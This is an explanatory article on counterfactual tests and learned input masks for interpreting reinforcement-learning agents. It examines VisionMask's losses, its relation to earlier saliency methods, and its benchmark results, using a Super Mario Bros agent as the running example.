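# Counterfactual tests of reinforcement-learning agents with learned input masks: what they reveal about a policy

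## What does it mean to ask why an agent chose one action and not another?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, takes actions in an environment such as a video game, receives rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more of them. Many agents process raw screen images with a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's numbers why an agent turned left, for example. Researchers instead alter the image, feed it back to the agent, and check whether its action changes. This test is counterfactual because it concerns what the agent would have done if the image had been different. In recent work, a second neural network chooses which part of the image to alter by producing a mask, a map of the pixels that the agent seems to rely on.

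In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers and notes that few of them use counterfactual methods.

### One frame of Super Mario

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents VisionMask, a system for learning masks, and includes an example from the game *Super Mario Bros*. Mario stands near a Piranha Plant, an enemy that kills him on contact, and the trained agent moves him left. When Zuo and colleagues erase the plant from the image, the agent chooses "jump right" instead.

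The agent has seven actions: stay in place, move left, move right, jump, jump right, and faster versions of the two rightward moves. Its input is a stack of four consecutive frames, because a single frame cannot show which way an enemy is moving. This input is strictly an observation, the term Saulières uses for partial information about the true situation, though papers on visual agents usually call it the state. The simulator keeps a fuller record, the game state, which the agent never receives.

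A policy is the function that turns a state into an action. It can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or it can give every action a probability, written π(a|s). In the second case, the network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Zuo and colleagues don't report probabilities for the Mario frame, so these are invented: 0.46 for left, 0.31 for jump right, 0.08 for move right, and 0.15 spread over the other four actions. Because an agent that samples from these probabilities could act differently on two viewings of the same frame, a flip has to mean a change in the most probable action.

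What shaped these probabilities is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{k+1}$$

R is the reward at each step, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps later adds 7.29 to the return. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. Some agents learn Q and take the action with the highest value, while others learn the action probabilities directly.

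### From "why left?" to "why left and not jump right?"

The question "Why did Mario go left?" has too many true answers, such as that training rewarded survival, that there is a plant, or that the left side of the screen is clear. "Why did Mario go left rather than jump right?" is easier to work with, because a good answer only has to identify what separates the two actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) gives the general form as "Why p rather than q?", where p is the fact and q is the foil, something that did not happen but that a user might have expected.

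One way to answer is to exhibit a situation in which the foil would have happened. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, define a counterfactual state accordingly. The agent is in state s and its policy picks action a. A counterfactual state s′ is a version of s with a minimal change, such that the policy picks a′ instead of a. Written as a search problem, with d for some measure of distance between images:

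$$\text{minimise } d(s, s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_{b}\, \pi(b \mid s') = a'$$

Their own illustration comes from *Space Invaders*, where an agent moves left and shoots. Take away one enemy and it moves right.

The definition does not specify the distance d, and the answer depends heavily on which distance is used. Removing the plant is a small change if d counts objects. If d measures differences in pixel values, faint speckle over the whole screen might be a smaller change that also flips the action, but it would explain nothing to a human viewer. Several states may also be equally close to s, each with a different alteration, in which case the question has several answers.

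The Mario test meets only part of this definition. Zuo and colleagues erase an object that the mask marks and see what the agent does. They do not search for the smallest change that would alter the action, and they do not choose the foil beforehand. If the agent had chosen "stay in place" once the plant was erased, the result would still have counted as a flip, but it would not have answered a question about jumping.

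### Three questions that share the word "counterfactual"

Papers with "counterfactual" in the title can have almost nothing in common. In the Mario test, the counterfactual is a different state. The policy stays frozen and only its input changes, to show what it would do if the plant were gone. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trace this version to work on classifiers, where the standard example is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change in the application. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) uses the same definition for agents and says it has so far been applied only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

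We can also ask what would have happened if Mario had jumped right with the plant still there. To test this, we leave the image unchanged and force the jump. Amitai and colleagues do this with a simulated car on a highway. At each moment, their program makes the agent take its second-best action and lets the ordinary policy drive for a few more steps (seven in their user studies). It then rewinds the simulator and continues with the agent's highest-ranked action. The viewer sees the two futures side by side. To choose which moments to show, they rank them by the difference in value between the last states of the two branches.

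For Mario, such a replay might show him landing on the plant. That would be a good reason to go left, but it would not establish that the policy responds to the plant. An agent that had memorised the level and went left at this spot out of habit would produce the same two videos. Amitai and colleagues say that their method does not explicitly answer the original "why" question and that users must infer the agent's preferences from the outcomes.

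Other work on actions compares longer stretches of behaviour. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes its definition from earlier research, which looks for a sequence of actions that differs from the original in at most k places and has a better outcome. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) use counterfactuals to train agents. Their models predict what another action would have led to under the same random events, so that the agent gets credit for its choices rather than its luck.

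One can also vary the policy itself. *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* (2023) starts from a policy with a known average return, sets a target return, and finds the smallest change to the policy that reaches it. The optimisation penalises distance from the target and from the original policy. *BXRL* (2026) gives a driving example of a possible result, in which the policy must shift probability from "faster" to "slower" when the nearest vehicle is close ahead to bring a measure of collisions down from 0.7 to 0.1, but can stay nearly unchanged elsewhere. Such a result shows how the agent could be better or worse, but gives little information about what in the frame made Mario go left.

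Learned masks address the question about states, but Gajcin and Dusparic doubt that this question is enough. An action may also be part of a longer plan, or depend on which of several goals the agent is pursuing. In their example, an autonomous taxi takes a longer route than its passenger expects, and the explanation may be its goal rather than anything visible on the road. They think explanations based on state features suit deterministic tasks with a single goal, and the Mario agent's task is fairly close to that. Its policy is also a fixed function of four frames, so only those frames can affect the action probabilities at the moment of choice. The frames don't explain why training produced this function rather than another.

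### Finding the pixels by blurring them

Researchers need some idea of which part of the input matters before they can erase it. The older tool for this is the saliency map, which scores each pixel by its importance to the agent's choice. Some methods compute these scores from the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found the resulting maps hard to interpret, which they attributed to the fact that a gradient can point towards changes with no physical meaning. They perturbed the image directly instead.

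Their procedure goes patch by patch. Take the current frame I at time t and make a blurred copy A(I) of it. Choose a location (i, j) and build a soft round spot M, close to 1 at that location and fading to 0 around it. Then mix the two images, so that the blur appears only inside the spot:

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Run the agent on the altered frame and compare its logits, π_u, with the logits for the original:

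$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

I₁:ₜ is the whole sequence of frames up to now, and I′₁:ₜ is the same sequence with the last frame blurred at one spot. A large S means that the spot mattered. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this at every fifth pixel across and down, so a single map of one of their 80-by-80 frames requires 256 altered copies. A similar formula with V in place of the logits measures how much each spot matters to the agent's estimate of its future reward. They chose a blur over a grey square because a square adds its own edges and colour, which the network may respond to. Blurring the ball in *Pong* only makes the agent's information about the ball's position less precise.

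There is decent evidence that blur-based saliency maps show what a policy relies on. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert player and added a row of "hint" pixels to the top of the screen that showed the expert's most probable move. Control agents got random hints. Both groups played at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. Their saliency maps differed clearly, however, with high scores concentrated on the hint pixels for the agents given real hints. A low score is harder to interpret because these agents had an internal memory instead of a frame stack, and the blur changed only the latest frame. An object the agent relied on could therefore score near zero because its position was still in memory from earlier frames.

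Another weakness of the formula is that it adds up changes over all actions, even when the question is only why the agent chose left. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish makes a bishop move that traps two enemy pieces. Removing White's queen, which has no part in the trap, makes every move worse, so the older methods mark the queen as important. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move attractive, so they mark the pawn too.

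The method that Puri and colleagues propose, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), discounts both effects. Let â be the chosen action and s′ the state after the disturbance. The first step converts action values into shares with a softmax and measures how much of its share â loses:

$$P(\hat a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(\hat a \mid s) - P(\hat a \mid s')$$

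If every action loses equally, as with the queen, Δp is zero. The next step leaves â out and applies the softmax to the remaining actions alone, which gives a distribution P_rem before and after the disturbance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, shows how much the disturbance reshuffled these other actions. The score combines the two quantities through a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either ingredient is low:

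$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S[f] = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

In the Mario example with invented probabilities, let the same seven numbers serve as logits for the Greydanus formula and action values for SARFA. Suppose that blurring the plant cuts the probability of left from 0.46 to 0.16 and the other six probabilities grow in proportion, so that jump right rises to 0.48 and becomes the chosen action. Suppose also that blurring a distant pipe keeps left at 0.46 but swaps the probabilities of jump right and move right. The plant scores 1.12 and the pipe 1.83 under the Greydanus formula, while under SARFA the plant scores 0.46 and the pipe zero. SARFA's ranking is clearly the useful one for explaining why Mario went left.

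Puri and colleagues also compared their maps with the judgement of three strong chess players, who marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's maps matched the players' choices better than the older methods' maps did. This tests whether the maps look right to experts, but Stockfish may find a good move in a different way than experts do.

### Why anyone would train a mask instead

Both methods disturb one feature at a time. If either of two Piranha Plants is enough to send Mario left, blurring just one won't change his action. Each plant therefore scores close to zero, though together they account for the whole decision. Puri and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that SARFA ignores dependencies between features. Zuo and colleagues object that if the agent is shown only the pixels that such a map scores highly, those pixels together may not reproduce its original action probabilities.

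The other objection is that a person fixes the rule for altering the input in advance. The blur has the same width whether it falls on a coin or a castle, and the method processes each new frame without using anything from the thousands before it. A rule that only removes things also cannot show that an absence matters. Puri and colleagues give the example of an empty square in chess, and in Mario it could be a gap in the ground. Finally, a fixed rule does not ensure that the altered input makes sense. SARFA would remove the king from a chessboard if its designers had not forbidden it.

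A network that learns masks from many frames can select several regions together and fit their outlines to the objects. The second objection still partly applies, because something has to fill the space where the plant was, and in VisionMask a person chooses the filler.

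## How is a mask learned from a trained agent?

VisionMask consists of two neural networks, the agent and an explainer. The agent's weights stay frozen throughout training. The explainer receives the same frames as the agent and outputs masks, which are useless at first. To improve them, the program applies a mask to the frames, runs the agent on the result, and adjusts the explainer according to how the agent's output compares with its original action, so nobody has to label any pixels.

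### From recorded play to edited frames

Zuo and colleagues first record the agent's inputs and actions as it plays. Their Mario agent is a publicly available network trained with PPO, a standard algorithm for learning action probabilities directly. They collected 9,693 state-action pairs from 31 levels and used 80 per cent of them for training.

The explainer uses the architecture of DeepLabv3, an image segmentation network that assigns each pixel to an object or to the background. A mask similarly requires one number per pixel. A sigmoid function maps each number to the range from 0 to 1. The explainer outputs one mask for each action available to the agent, so it produces seven for each state in Mario. A value near 1 in the mask for "left" means that the pixel contributes strongly to going left.

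Each mask mᵢ turns the state s into two edited states:

$$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i), \qquad \tilde s_i = s \odot (1 - m_i) + r \odot m_i$$

The masked state sᵢ keeps what the mask marks and replaces the rest with the reference value r, and the leftover state s̃ᵢ does the reverse. Mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a pixel can be partly replaced. With a mask value of 0.9 and a reference value of 100, a pixel of brightness 200 becomes 190 in the masked state and 110 in the leftover state. For Mario, r is the background colour of the frame, which gave more balanced results than the three other reference values that Zuo and colleagues tried.

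The agent then processes all the edited states, 14 of them for each Mario state. Let z_ij be its logit for action j when it receives the masked state sᵢ. A loss function condenses the agent's outputs into one number, and the explainer's weights move in whatever direction reduces that number. To find the direction, the program works backwards from the loss, through the agent, to the edited pixels and then to the mask. For a single pixel x, the part of the gradient that passes through the masked state is

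$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i[x]} = (s[x] - r[x]) \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i[x]}$$

This calculation uses the agent's weights but does not change them. Training the explainer therefore requires access to the agent's network. Once trained, the explainer needs only a state and the agent's action to produce its masks in one pass. Each agent needs its own explainer.

The factor s − r limits what a mask can show, because masking a pixel that already has the filler's colour changes nothing and gives a zero gradient. A gap in the ground in *Super Mario Bros* shows the sky behind it, so if the filler is sky-coloured, no mask can erase the gap. At best, the explainer can mark the edges of the ground on either side.

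### Contrasting the chosen action with the others

Let a be the action that the agent chose in the original state. The full loss is

$$L = L_{pos} + L_{neg} + \lambda_{ne} L_{ne} + \lambda_{area} L_{area}$$

where a person sets the two weights λ. L_pos involves only the mask for a:

$$L_{pos} = -\frac{1}{K} \log \frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_{aj}}}$$

The fraction is the probability of action a when the agent receives only the pixels that this mask marks, and the loss L_pos falls as that probability rises. Zuo and colleagues describe the general aim as keeping the agent's action probabilities close to the original ones, but minimizing L_pos can move them further away. If the agent gives left a probability of 0.46 on the full frame, a mask that raises it to 0.95 has a lower loss than one that reproduces 0.46. A low L_pos therefore means that the marked pixels are enough to produce the action,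 but the mask may well omit parts of the frame that made the agent less certain.

L_neg brings in the masks for the other actions:

$$L_{neg} = -\frac{1}{K} \log \frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_{i} e^{z_{ia}}}$$

The numerator is the same, but the denominator now sums over masks instead of actions. This loss compares the logit for a under a's own mask with its logit under every other mask. To lower the loss, the other masks have to leave out whatever supports a.

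Suppose that Mario had only three actions and that the agent chose left. These are invented logits for the three masked states:

| Mask applied | Left | Jump right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for left | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mask for jump right | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Mask for stay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

L_pos uses the top row. Exponentiating its entries gives 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, so left has a probability of 20.09/23.80, or 0.844. The negative logarithm is 0.170, and dividing by the three actions gives L_pos = 0.057. L_neg uses the "Left" column, where the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.65. The fraction is 20.09/24.45, or 0.821, and the same steps give L_neg = 0.066.

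If the mask for jump right also marked the Piranha Plant, the logit for left under that mask might rise from 1.0 to 3.0. L_pos would stay at 0.057 because the top row wouldn't change, but L_neg would rise to 0.244. If the explainer produced the same mask for every action, all the values in the column would be equal and L_neg would be log(3)/3, or 0.366. The loss thus discourages the explainer from highlighting the most conspicuous object regardless of the action.

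For an agent like Mario's, L_neg can also depend partly on something that has no effect on behaviour. Adding 4 to every logit in the jump-right row raises L_neg from 0.066 to 0.712, but the agent's action probabilities in that row stay the same because a shift common to all actions doesn't affect softmax. In two of their other environments, Zuo and colleagues use agents that learn action values. For those agents, the common level represents how much reward the agent expects, so L_neg mixes a preference for left with the reward expected from the state as a whole.

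Neither loss requires the mask for "jump right" to make the agent jump right in this frame. Zuo and colleagues left that requirement out because they prioritized faithfulness to the chosen action. The explainer learns what supports a jump from other frames, in which the agent did jump. For the frame with the plant, only the mask for "left" was trained directly, so the mask for "jump right" is much weaker evidence of what would have made Mario jump.

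### What the mask leaves behind, and how big it may be

A mask could satisfy both contrast losses and still miss something the agent relies on. With two Piranha Plants on the screen, for example, marking one of them may be enough. The entropy loss addresses this by testing the leftover states:

$$L_{ne} = \frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} \tilde p_{ij} \log \tilde p_{ij}$$

Here p̃_ij is the probability of action j in the leftover state s̃ᵢ. The inner sum is lowest when all actions are equally probable. With three actions, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give −0.64, while an even split gives −1.10. If there were two plants and the explainer marked only one, the leftover state would still contain the other and the agent would still go left, so training favors marking both.

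However, an even split between actions is a questionable target. An agent may have a default action on an empty screen, such as running right for a Mario agent. Its action probabilities could then be far from uniform even if the leftover state contains nothing important. Pushing them closer to uniform would mean leaving some pattern of pixels that happens to offset this default, which has little to do with why Mario avoided the plant.

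The entropy loss also covers all K masks, so it conflicts with L_neg. The mask for jump right has to mark the plant to make its leftover state uninformative, but has to leave the plant out to lower L_neg. The weight λ_ne determines which loss has more influence.

Marking the entire image would be an easy way to reduce both L_pos and L_ne, so the last loss concerns size. With Z for the number of pixels, Zuo and colleagues print it as

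$$L_{area} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} \left| \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{x} m_k[x] - a_{max} \right|$$

Their text does not match this formula. They write that they limit only the maximum area, because masks for actions the agent did not choose should be free to be all zeros. But the absolute value penalises a deviation in either direction. With a_max at 0.1, a blank mask gets the same penalty as one that covers a fifth of the screen. A loss that fits the text would be max(0, mean mask value − a_max), which is zero for any mask smaller than the limit.

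If Zuo and colleagues' program follows the printed formula, it pushes every mask towards covering a tenth of the screen, whether or not that much of the screen supports the action. A viewer might then take a highlighted bush for a reason when it is only there to make up the area. When they raised a_max from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.4, the masks became much less concentrated, while their faithfulness scores hardly changed. The printed formula would produce such padding, but a one-sided area loss might too, because the entropy loss also favours larger masks. It would penalise a blank mask, for example, because the leftover state would be the original image, where the agent has a clear preference. One would need the training code to tell which version they used.

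### Which of the losses make a difference?

Zuo and colleagues trained several versions on Mario, adding one loss at a time. "Same action" is the share of test states in which the agent acts the same on the masked state as on the original. Insertion starts from the filler alone and adds pixels in order of their mask value, tracking the probability of the chosen action, so higher scores are better. Deletion removes pixels from the full image in the same order, so lower scores are better. Sparseness is high if a few pixels hold most of the mask's total value. Instability measures how much the mask changes when the image changes slightly. All figures are percentages.

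| Losses used | Same action | Insertion | Deletion | Sparseness | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast only | 96.7 | 56.7 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 99.3 |
| Contrast + entropy | 96.5 | 56.5 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 96.0 |
| Contrast + entropy + area | 95.9 | 67.6 | 20.4 | 62.3 | 62.6 |
| Contrast + entropy + area + smoothness | 95.6 | 64.6 | 20.7 | 60.5 | 68.8 |

Adding the entropy loss to the contrast losses alone has almost no effect. Adding the area loss as well raises insertion by 11 points and more than doubles sparseness, but lowers agreement by 0.6 points. Perhaps the entropy loss becomes useful only when the mask has to be small, because only then is there much outside it to test. No version has the area loss without the entropy loss, so we can't confirm this from the table. Adding a smoothness loss, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, makes the results slightly worse,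 and VisionMask omits it.

More importantly, every version contains both contrast losses, so the experiment doesn't test whether contrasting actions helps, although that is the main idea of the paper. The numbers also warrant some caution, because the standard version, with contrast, entropy and area, has a sparseness of 62.3 here, against 82.3 for VisionMask on Mario in the main results. The table also reports no variation between repeated runs, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

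### Where the recipe came from

Most of VisionMask's components come from work on image classifiers. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, wanted to replace methods that search for a mask separately for each image. Such a search usually took more than 100 steps, and the resulting mask tended to fit quirks of the one image. They trained a network to output masks instead, and it could process over 100 images a second. For a class c and a classifier that gives it probability f_c, their loss is

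$$L = -\log f_c(X_{keep}) + w_1 \, f_c(X_{cut})^{w_2} + w_3 \, \text{roughness} + w_4 \, \text{size}$$

X_keep is the image with a filler outside the mask, and X_cut is the image with the filler inside it, both computed with the same formula that VisionMask uses. Size is the average mask value, and the w's are constants set by hand. The logarithm rewards a region that is enough for the classifier to recognise the class, and the X_cut term rewards a region whose removal prevents recognition. Dabkowski and Gal only require the chosen class to become improbable after the removal, whereas VisionMask has a stricter criterion, that the leftover state should make all actions equally probable.

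They also ran into a problem that matters for agents. Their network takes the class as an input, but at first it ignored this input and always masked the dominant object. To fix this, they asked for a class that was not in the image in 30 per cent of cases and penalised any mask the network produced for it. L_neg plays a similar role in VisionMask.

The more serious problem is that a mask can add evidence that was not in the input. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a picture of a cat almost imperceptibly, yet stops the classifier from recognising the cat. To make such masks less likely, they penalised roughness and chose the filler at random each time, using a strong blur in half the cases and a random colour with noise in the rest. They add that a trained network has more difficulty producing these patterns than a search on a single image. VisionMask also uses a trained network,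 but it has no roughness penalty and its filler follows a fixed rule for each game, so the explainer can adapt to the filler.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, brought trained masks to agents with a system they call SSINet. It reuses the part of the agent that processes images, freezes it, and trains a second part to turn the resulting features into a mask. This speeds up training and, they argue, keeps the mask compatible with the agent. The training data are 50,000 state-action pairs from the agent's own play. With f(s) for the mask and α for the weight of the size penalty, the loss is

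$$L_{mask} = \sum_{i} \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \pi(f(s_i) \odot s_i) - \pi(s_i) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert f(s_i) \rVert_1$$

SSINet produces one mask per state, not one per action, and is trained to reproduce the agent's original output. Its loss penalizes a mask that makes the agent more confident than it was, whereas L_pos would reward it. The loss does not test the leftover image, so with two plants it would be enough to mark one. SSINet multiplies the image by the mask, so the filler is always black. In the Atari game *Tennis*, some important features are already black, so masking them has no effect. Shi and colleagues had to add a small value to every pixel before the method would work there.

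Shi and colleagues tested SSINet on Atari games and on Duckietown, a driving simulator in which the agent sets its speed and steering angle. On nine of ten Duckietown maps, the agent earned more reward with masked images than with full ones. They take this as evidence that the masks keep relevant information and filter out the rest. That seems right, but the difference in reward also means that the masked agent did not behave quite like the original. They also trained new agents that could see only the pixels marked by one of three methods. In the racing game *Enduro*, agents with SSINet's pixels scored 2,755, against 1,741 with the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues and 820 with a gradient method. This shows that the marked pixels contain enough information to play well, but a new agent could use them differently than the original did.

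The mask depends on the weight α. As Shi and colleagues increased α, the masks for the driving agent shrank to the inner sides of the lane markings and to the markings nearest the car. They interpreted this as a ranking of importance, which is a sensible use of α. But the same agent in the same state has many masks, so someone who looks at only one is relying on the researchers' choice of α.

The earlier method closest to VisionMask is Explainer, which Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) built for image classifiers in *What You See is What You Classify*. Both methods use DeepLabv3 to produce one mask per class, and VisionMask takes its entropy loss from Explainer. Explainer is trained with the true contents of each image as labels, so Stalder and colleagues assume that the classifier performs very well on its training images. An agent's decisions have no correct answers to use as labels,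 so VisionMask uses whatever action the agent took. It can therefore produce masks for bad decisions as well as good ones.

Zuo and colleagues object mainly to how Explainer handles classes that are absent from the image. It merges their masks into one by taking the highest value at each pixel, and optimizes the result only to be small and smooth. That may be fine for a good classifier, which gives absent classes probabilities near zero. But an agent often has several actions that are nearly as probable as the chosen one, and it is useful to know which parts of the input support them.

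Explainer also handles mask size differently. It sorts the mask's values and penalizes the mask if too few are close to 1 or too many are above 0, so the area can vary between a minimum and a maximum without penalty. When Zuo and colleagues added this penalty to VisionMask, the insertion score on Mario dropped from 67.6 to 64.3, but the masks became sparser and more stable. They preferred their own version for its faithfulness and slightly faster training.

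### From the 2024 preprint to the 2025 paper

The first version of VisionMask, described in a 2024 preprint, was much closer to Explainer. Zuo and colleagues built edited states only from the mask for the chosen action. They merged the other masks into one, as Explainer does, and the loss on this merged mask had only size and smoothness terms. In any given frame, training could therefore only shrink and smooth the masks for actions the agent did not take. The preprint already used the word "contrastive", but it referred to the contrast between the marked and unmarked regions of a single mask.

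In the IJCAI 2025 version, every mask produces its own edited states, and L_neg compares them. The entropy loss applies to all the masks instead of one, the target a_max replaces a plain penalty on average size, and the smoothness loss is dropped. Zuo and colleagues also added a driving simulator and a 3D shooting game to the original four games, and added Explainer to the methods they compare with. Agreement between masked and original actions on Mario rose from about 91 to 96 per cent between versions. Because so much changed at once, it is hard to tell how much of the gain is due to contrasting the actions.

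### Masks over time, and masks for robots

The similarly named *StateMask* (2023), by Cheng, Wu and colleagues, instead looks for the moments in a game that mattered most to the final reward. Its mask network leaves the image unchanged and outputs a 0 or a 1 at each time step. With a 0 the agent acts normally, and with a 1 it takes a random action. The network is trained to keep the average total reward of this partly random agent as close as possible to that of the original. Always choosing 0 would achieve this trivially, so training must also encourage random actions. The steps where the agent still acts normally are the critical ones. In the Mario example, StateMask might find that the moment beside the plant was critical because a random action there is often fatal, but it would not show that the plant was the reason Mario moved left. *RICE* (2024), a method for improving agents whose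 training has stalled, uses StateMask to find the critical steps. *MAGIC-MASK* extends StateMask to several agents that share information about which states they have masked.

Other researchers train a mask together with the agent. In *MaDi* (2023), a mask network dims distracting parts of the image before it reaches the agent's own networks. The masks start out uniformly grey and begin to pick out relevant objects after a few updates. Since the agent learns to act on masked images, the mask is part of the policy and can't explain an agent already trained without one.

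Masks also appear in work on vision-language-action models, again usually to improve performance. These models are robot policies that take camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions as input. *Cloak* (2026) uses a mask computed from the robot's geometry to hide its hand from the policy, so that the policy can control a different hand without further training. *Mask World Model* (2026) trains a network to predict how object masks will change over time and a policy to act on those predictions. *MaskVLA* (2026) uses visual masking to counter overfitting to particular trajectories. None of the three trains a mask to explain a frozen policy.

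VisionMask's method would need changes to work on such robots. It needs a finite list of actions, with one mask for each, while the policy behind *Cloak* outputs a series of joint positions that can take any value in a range. A question like "Why left and not jump right?" has no obvious equivalent when the alternatives are infinitely many slightly different movements. SSINet would be the easier starting point because its loss only compares two outputs of the policy and already works for steering angles. Researchers would still have to decide how large a difference in movement counts as a different action.

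## Do learned masks find what the agent uses?

No one knows exactly which pixels made Mario go left, so researchers have no correct mask to compare with VisionMask's output. They have to judge masks indirectly, either by showing the agent edited frames and recording how its output changes, or by measuring properties of the mask itself. Zuo and colleagues report that VisionMask scores better than competing methods on most of these measures, but a mask can do well on some of them without showing what the agent relied on.

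### Scoring a mask without knowing the right answer

The simplest measure is masked accuracy, the "same action" figure from the experiments on the losses. Over N test states, with s′ for the masked version of a state s, it is

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_b \pi(b \mid s'_n) = \arg\max_b \pi(b \mid s_n)\big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't.

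Insertion and deletion, also familiar from those experiments, follow the probability of the original action as the program restores or removes pixels in order of their mask value. If p_k is that probability after the program has restored k of the Z pixels, the insertion score is

$$\text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{k=1}^{Z} p_k$$

Deletion is the same average, taken as the program removes pixels. In an invented frame of four pixels, the agent gives left a probability of 0.46. If the pixels that show the Piranha Plant are added first, the probabilities might be 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.46, for an insertion score of 0.47. If they are added last, the probabilities might be 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.46, for a score of 0.21. The score depends only on the order of the pixels, so a map with values of 0.51 and 0.49 gets the same score as one with values of 1 and 0, though a viewer could hardly read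 the first.

The other two measures do not involve the agent at all. The local Lipschitz estimate, which appeared earlier as "instability", measures robustness by the worst case among the neighbours of a state:

$$\hat{L}(s) = \max_{\lVert s - s' \rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert f(s) - f(s') \rVert}{\lVert s - s' \rVert}$$

Here f is the explainer and ε sets how far away a neighbour may be. Lower is supposed to be better, but an explainer that produced the same mask for every frame would score zero, the best possible value. A faithful mask should also sometimes change abruptly. If the agent switches from moving left to jumping right when the plant rises by one pixel, the reasons for its action may change too.

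Sparseness is the Gini index of the mask's values, a formula economists use to measure income inequality. A mask with four equal pixels scores 0, and a four-pixel mask with all its value in one pixel scores 0.75. The maximum approaches 1 as the number of pixels grows. A sparse mask is easier to read, but it can easily highlight the wrong pixels.

### VisionMask against five other methods

The IJCAI 2025 version tests VisionMask on *Super Mario Bros*, the Atari games *Enduro*, *Seaquest* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, the 3D shooting game VizDoom and a highway driving simulator. It compares VisionMask with five other methods: the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, Explainer, and two from work on classifiers, LIME and RISE. LIME divides an image into patches of similar pixels and fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near that image. RISE covers the image with many random masks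 and measures their effect on the output. Each cell below gives VisionMask's score, then the best score among the other five methods, in per cent.

| Environment | Masked accuracy | Insertion | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 95.9 vs 92.2 (Explainer) | 67.6 vs 49.0 (Explainer) | 20.4 vs 18.9 (RISE) |
| Enduro | 98.7 vs 90.3 (RISE) | 41.2 vs 39.1 (RISE) | 32.9 vs 33.3 (SARFA) |
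| Seaquest | 99.6 vs 95.3 (Explainer) | 34.3 vs 30.0 (Explainer) | 6.4 vs 7.6 (SARFA) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7 vs 97.6 (Explainer) | 62.8 vs 59.2 (Explainer) | 17.0 vs 18.8 (SARFA) |
| VizDoom | 87.8 vs 84.2 (Explainer) | 18.1 vs 17.6 (Explainer) | 14.2 vs 14.4 (Explainer) |
| Highway | 98.1 vs 97.6 (SARFA) | 25.8 vs 25.6 (SARFA) | 19.8 vs 20.0 (LIME, RISE) |

VisionMask wins 17 of the 18 comparisons and loses to RISE on Mario deletion. Its lead is 18.6 points on Mario insertion, by far the largest in the table, but only 0.2 points on Highway insertion.

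A difference of 0.2 points could well be noise. The table doesn't list standard deviations, but the 2024 preprint gives one of 26 points across test frames for VisionMask's insertion score on Mario. With 970 test frames, the standard error of the average is about 0.8 points, and probably more because frames from the same game resemble each other. Scoring two methods on the same frames allows a more precise comparison than that, but these numbers are still not a good enough reason to choose one method over another for the driving simulator.

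The Highway scores also cover a very narrow range, with all six methods between 22.1 and 25.8 on insertion. The agent there learns action values, which a softmax turns into probabilities. If it has five actions, with a value of 10.0 for the best one and 9.8 for each of the others, it will always take the best action, but the softmax gives that action a probability of only 0.23, barely above an even split of 0.20. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would leave the agent's preferences the same but spread these probabilities far apart. Insertion scores from such an agent are therefore hard to compare with scores from the Mario agent, which learned probabilities directly.

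Even VisionMask's large lead over Explainer on Mario, with insertion scores of 67.6 and 49.0, is less certain than it looks. In the experiment on the area limit, VisionMask scores 57.0 at the recommended limit of 0.1. The two runs may differ in some other setting. If 57.0 is more typical, the lead is 8 points instead of 18.6.

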